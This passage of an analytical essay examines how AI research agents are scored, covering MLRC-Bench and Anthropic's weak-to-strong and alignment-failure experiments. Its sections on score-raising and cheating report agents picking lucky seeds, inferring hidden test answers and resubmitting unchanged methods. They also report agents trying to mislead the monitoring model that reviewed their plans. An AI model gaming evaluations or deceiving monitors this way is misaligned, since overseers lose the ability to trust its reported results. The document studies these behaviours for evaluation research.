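How well the rerun confirms the original depends on the scale. The two agree within about half a point on mean gap closed. On percentage over the baseline, GPT-4o was clearly above the baselines in the original and below them in the rerun. The agreement on mean gap closed is partly a coincidence, because the rerun's worse result on trigger recovery and better result on unlearning nearly cancel. They don't cancel on the percentage scale, because trigger recovery counts ten times as much as unlearning there.

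The changes could come from the different testing rule and helper model, or from the repairs the developer had to make to the software for most of the tasks. The documentation also doesn't give the number of attempts behind each best result. If there were fewer than eight, we should expect lower results.

The developer also ran the original code twice on action localisation and found that the agent behaved almost identically in the original and new versions. This supports the new implementation. However, no configuration closed even 1% of the gap on that task in the original experiment, so these runs wouldn't have revealed a problem that affected only successful methods, such as those for trigger recovery.

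The new version also changes the headline average by leaving out unlearning as well as rainfall, because somebody has to submit the unlearning result to Kaggle by hand. Those two tasks had the greatest influence on the original ranking of Claude and gemini-exp-1206. Over the remaining five tasks, Claude averages 8.8% and gemini-exp-1206 averages 3.3% in the original results (own arithmetic), so a technical decision about which tasks can run automatically moves Claude from last place to first.

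### When a crash scores 0

If a run ends in an error, the Inspect Evals version records 0 on both scales. This lowers the overall average only if that average is positive, a condition the documentation leaves out. In the rerun, GPT-4o fell below the baseline on five of the six tasks. If its runs on those five had ended in errors instead, the mean fraction of the gap it closed would have risen from −1.1% to 0.3%.

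The practical argument for the rule is that a researcher whose agent crashes still has the baseline, so nothing is lost. But a researcher who sees that a method does worse than the baseline can also discard it, so by the same reasoning that result should count as 0. Scoring crashes at 0 and visible losses below 0 treats two equally harmless failures differently and gives the higher score to the agent that didn't produce a working program.

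The problem gets worse when an agent is scored by its best of eight runs. An agent that crashes in 20% of its runs has an 83% chance of crashing at least once in eight, assuming the runs are independent. If each crash counts as a score of 0, one crash is enough to keep the agent's best score from being negative, however bad its other methods are. A more reliable agent that always produces a valid method slightly worse than the baseline would get a lower score.

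The score assigned to a crashed run can change a model's rank. If all eight of Claude's unlearning attempts had crashed and each crash scored 0, its mean gap closed would be 8.3% instead of −5.2%, and it would rank second among the five models. If each crash scored −100%, as in NatureBench, its mean would be −5.9% and it would still rank last (own arithmetic).

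## What the score shows about research ability

A score near 0 can come from broken code or a weak idea, and a success rate doesn't separate the two either. Suppose one agent has a good idea in half of its attempts and gets a fifth of those ideas to work, while another has a good idea in a fifth of its attempts and gets half of them to work. Both agents succeed in 10% of attempts, but the first needs better debugging and the second needs better ideas.

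### Errors and weak ideas in the low-scoring runs

To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues went through the records of all 56 runs by gemini-exp-1206, eight for each task. In 11.5% of all steps, the agent called a tool with wrong arguments, often made-up parameter names. When a script stopped with an error, the agent fixed it only 17.2% of the time. It was most successful at fixing out-of-memory errors and never fixed a runtime error, which usually came from arrays of numbers with the wrong shape.

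This suggests that poor coding held the agent back, but the results for individual tasks don't fit that explanation very well. The agent fixed the largest share of its errors on LLM merging, where it closed 5.0% of the gap. On rainfall prediction, it only partly fixed most of its errors but closed 43.1%. Because only the best of eight attempts counts, an agent can make many errors and still score well if one good version runs.

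Weak ideas also contributed to the low scores. The agent spent very few of its steps analysing the problem or thinking of approaches, and in some runs it submitted with steps left over. For example, the o3-mini solution that merged models by taking the median of their parameters had working code but performed slightly worse than the baseline.

The 17.2% is a rough figure. It relies on a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether the agent fixed each error, and all the runs come from one model from late 2024.

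### Novelty and effectiveness

The agents' measured results had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how innovative OpenAI's o1 model judged their ideas to be. Zhang and colleagues had o1 summarise the idea behind each working solution and rate it from 1 to 5 for innovativeness and four other qualities. Hiding the code from o1 made little difference.

There is good evidence that o1's opinion is no substitute for an objective test, at least for these solutions. The model often gave favourable ratings to agents whose solutions were generally worse than the baseline.

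Critics of the score can cite the same number, because if novelty and performance are unrelated, a high score doesn't show that the agent had a new idea. The agent may have adapted a solution available online.

Neither side can conclude that novelty is useless. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, approximately as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

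where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. If the true correlation were 0.4 and both reliabilities were 0.3 (invented figures), the observed correlation would be about 0.12. The reliabilities here may well be low, since o1's ratings are one model's opinion and most results lie so close to the baseline that their order is partly chance.

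### Nine agents and a weak teacher

High scores are also hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment whose score of 0.97 becomes 422% when the human result is the upper reference. The problem was again how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers computed the performance gap recovered (PGR) on test data drawn partly from the same collections as the training data and partly from two others.

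Two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days of work, which was the result for the agents to beat. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, each in its own isolated workspace. They shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour.

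Several of the agents' methods are recognisable research ideas. One keeps only the half of the training examples where the teacher's labels best match how the student already groups similar texts. This method scored 0.75 and resembles Guo and Yang's, which kept the examples that the teacher labelled most consistently.

People still made some important choices. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached a little less than three times the human PGR, or somewhat under 0.69 (own arithmetic). More detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, made the results worse.

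### Transfer to mathematics, code and a production model

A method that works on only one set of chatbot answers is a minor discovery, so Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer programs. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The agents' findings were therefore partly general but also depended in part on the data or the models.

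The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from the production model because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two answers. One trial of one method is weak evidence about the agents' other ideas, but it shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful gain on a large one.

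### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. The simplest was to pick lucky random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, so the same method gets slightly different scores with different seeds. If a method averages a PGR of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds (invented figures), an agent that tries 100 seeds and keeps the best one can report 0.60 without improving the method. In an extreme case, one agent used its luckiest model to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

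Some agents worked out a few of the hidden test answers from how the score changed between submissions. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and used that in place of the teacher's labels. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which would be sensible in ordinary work. But the research question was how to learn from a weak teacher, and a method that bypasses the teacher doesn't answer that question, whatever its score.

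None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on data from a different source, a standard check for overfitting, didn't expose the tricks on the mathematics and code tasks, because they worked on that data too. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified entries that used them. The researchers chose the chatbot task for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

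Even a legitimate score of 0.97 would somewhat overestimate how well the method works on new data because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, unlimited submissions let the agents tune against the test set. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the agents discovered something.

Anthropic's researchers chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic doesn't claim the result shows that Claude is a general-purpose alignment scientist.

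### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment with stricter rules, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each type of failure for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed methods and trained the model with each one for about half an hour.

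The score measured how much of the headroom above the untrained model a method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored 0 if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 44 | 96% |
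| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
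| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 221 | 26% |

The agents tried the most methods on sycophancy, where they closed the least headroom, and the fewest on reward hacking, where they closed the most. The percentages probably depend a good deal on the benchmarks and the five small target models, so they don't show that agents are nearly four times better at research on reward hacking than on sycophancy.

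Chen and colleagues made the score harder to game than it had been in April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time to see how the score changed. A monitoring model checked the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before they received the result. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

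Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is a fairly low bar, since a method that closed 80% of the headroom on the visible benchmarks would pass by closing 5% on the hidden one. But the gains also appeared on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A further test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns of conversation. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri result is the cleanest of these tests, because Chen and colleagues had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to examine further.

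Using several benchmarks at once seems to have mattered. When agents optimised only one, the resulting method didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also tried a production-scale model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had 60 hours to create training data for it. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This looks much better than the production trial in April, but the two aren't directly comparable because the agent worked on the large model itself in August, while the researchers transferred a method from small models in April. The agent also optimised against the same Petri audit that produced its final score.

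### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

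Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could build on it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above 0. Under the geometric mean, an idea that helped on two benchmarks and failed on the third would get 0. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

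Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. As an illustration, if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The true bias is smaller because some methods were better than others. Each human idea, by contrast, got one evaluation with three random seeds.

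Anthropic's summary of the study gives a more striking contrast for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

The experiment also compared thirty runs that began with a human idea to thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence that the agents didn't need human ideas for problems of this type. It is weaker evidence that they have good ideas of their own, because both groups read the same literature and mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same approach from an earlier paper.

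Two additional agents had to keep proposing methods until a language model judged one to be sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Scores on the known benchmarks were as good as before or better. In the Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases don't establish much, but they fit the near-zero correlation between novelty and performance in MLRC-Bench.

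### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories

After the runs, a monitoring model read all 1,601 trajectories, one for each proposed method, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. These categories overlap. Only one of the methods reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from the reported results.

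The true rate could be higher than the 2.4% the monitor found. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because such plans still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

### Two research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional GPU credit to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.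 The original papers' authors then graded the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the agents had chosen their data and experiments without good reasons and had drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. One agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work.

Programming wasn't the obstacle for the agents, which ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and solved every technical problem except one bug in the scaffold. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. Gemini-exp-1206 fixed 17.2% of its errors, but on different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, for current agents, a poor result on open-ended work seems much more likely to come from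 bad judgement than from broken code.

The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also had access to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than changing the research.

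Kirgis and colleagues found no serious gaming, however. They saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the results contradicted. Both authors also found minor results of interest.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a different scaffold, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The August experiment used the same model, so the contrast with it can't be due to the model. The most obvious difference is that the agents in August learned after each attempt whether they had made progress, but they also worked in teams of five and on more familiar problems.

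### How agents and people reach their scores

Even on problems with a score, agents and people tend to work differently. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of code from 430 human attempts at seven Kaggle competitions with successive versions from two agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits one solution at a time, while MLEvolve maintains several branches. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and had twelve hours.

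People made a major change of direction, such as a new type of model or a new way of validating it, in 25% of their edits. Codex did so in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. After MLEvolve's changes, later gains and losses cancelled out on average, while people's scores tended to improve after theirs. The strongest competitors also went back to abandoned approaches in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of these returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

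The people had weeks and the agents had hours, which may explain some of these differences. The human records are also incomplete because they contain only publicly saved versions. But the comparison shows why two agents that close the same share of the gap may need quite different improvements. Their final scores alone could not have shown that Codex should change direction more often and MLEvolve more selectively.

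The diagnosis was also useful. When Yan and colleagues gave Codex a planning guide based on what people did, its results improved in five of the seven competitions, and any change in the other two was within the noise. Giving Codex the same reminders without the planning advice didn't help.

### Objective scores against expert judgement

Defenders of gap closed can reply that an imperfect objective score is still better than a reviewer's opinion of a paper. They have good evidence that peer review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A test script gives nearly the same score every time, costs little to run and isn't influenced by confident writing.

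Acceptance by reviewers has a best-of-k problem too, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids this by reporting all four attempts to have agents produce a paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted at an experimental venue for papers with AI systems as first authors.

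The reply is convincing where a problem already has a good metric, but it leaves out the work of finding one. In both Anthropic experiments, people chose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and in April they also had to notice that some high-scoring methods didn't address the question. Choosing what to measure and recognising a misleading result are part of research, but a score that relies on people to do both can't test whether an agent can do them. Expert graders can test this, although they take days per paper and may be biased.

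How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. If most progress comes from improving well-defined metrics, agents that close most of the gap could speed it up considerably, even if they write poor papers. The scores are much less informative if progress depends more on choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows the proportions for frontier AI development. Researchers could at least test whether models that are better at one kind of work are also better at the other. They could give a range of models both kinds of task and compare the share of the gap each model closes with the grades experts give its papers. The comparison would need many more than two papers, including some good ones.
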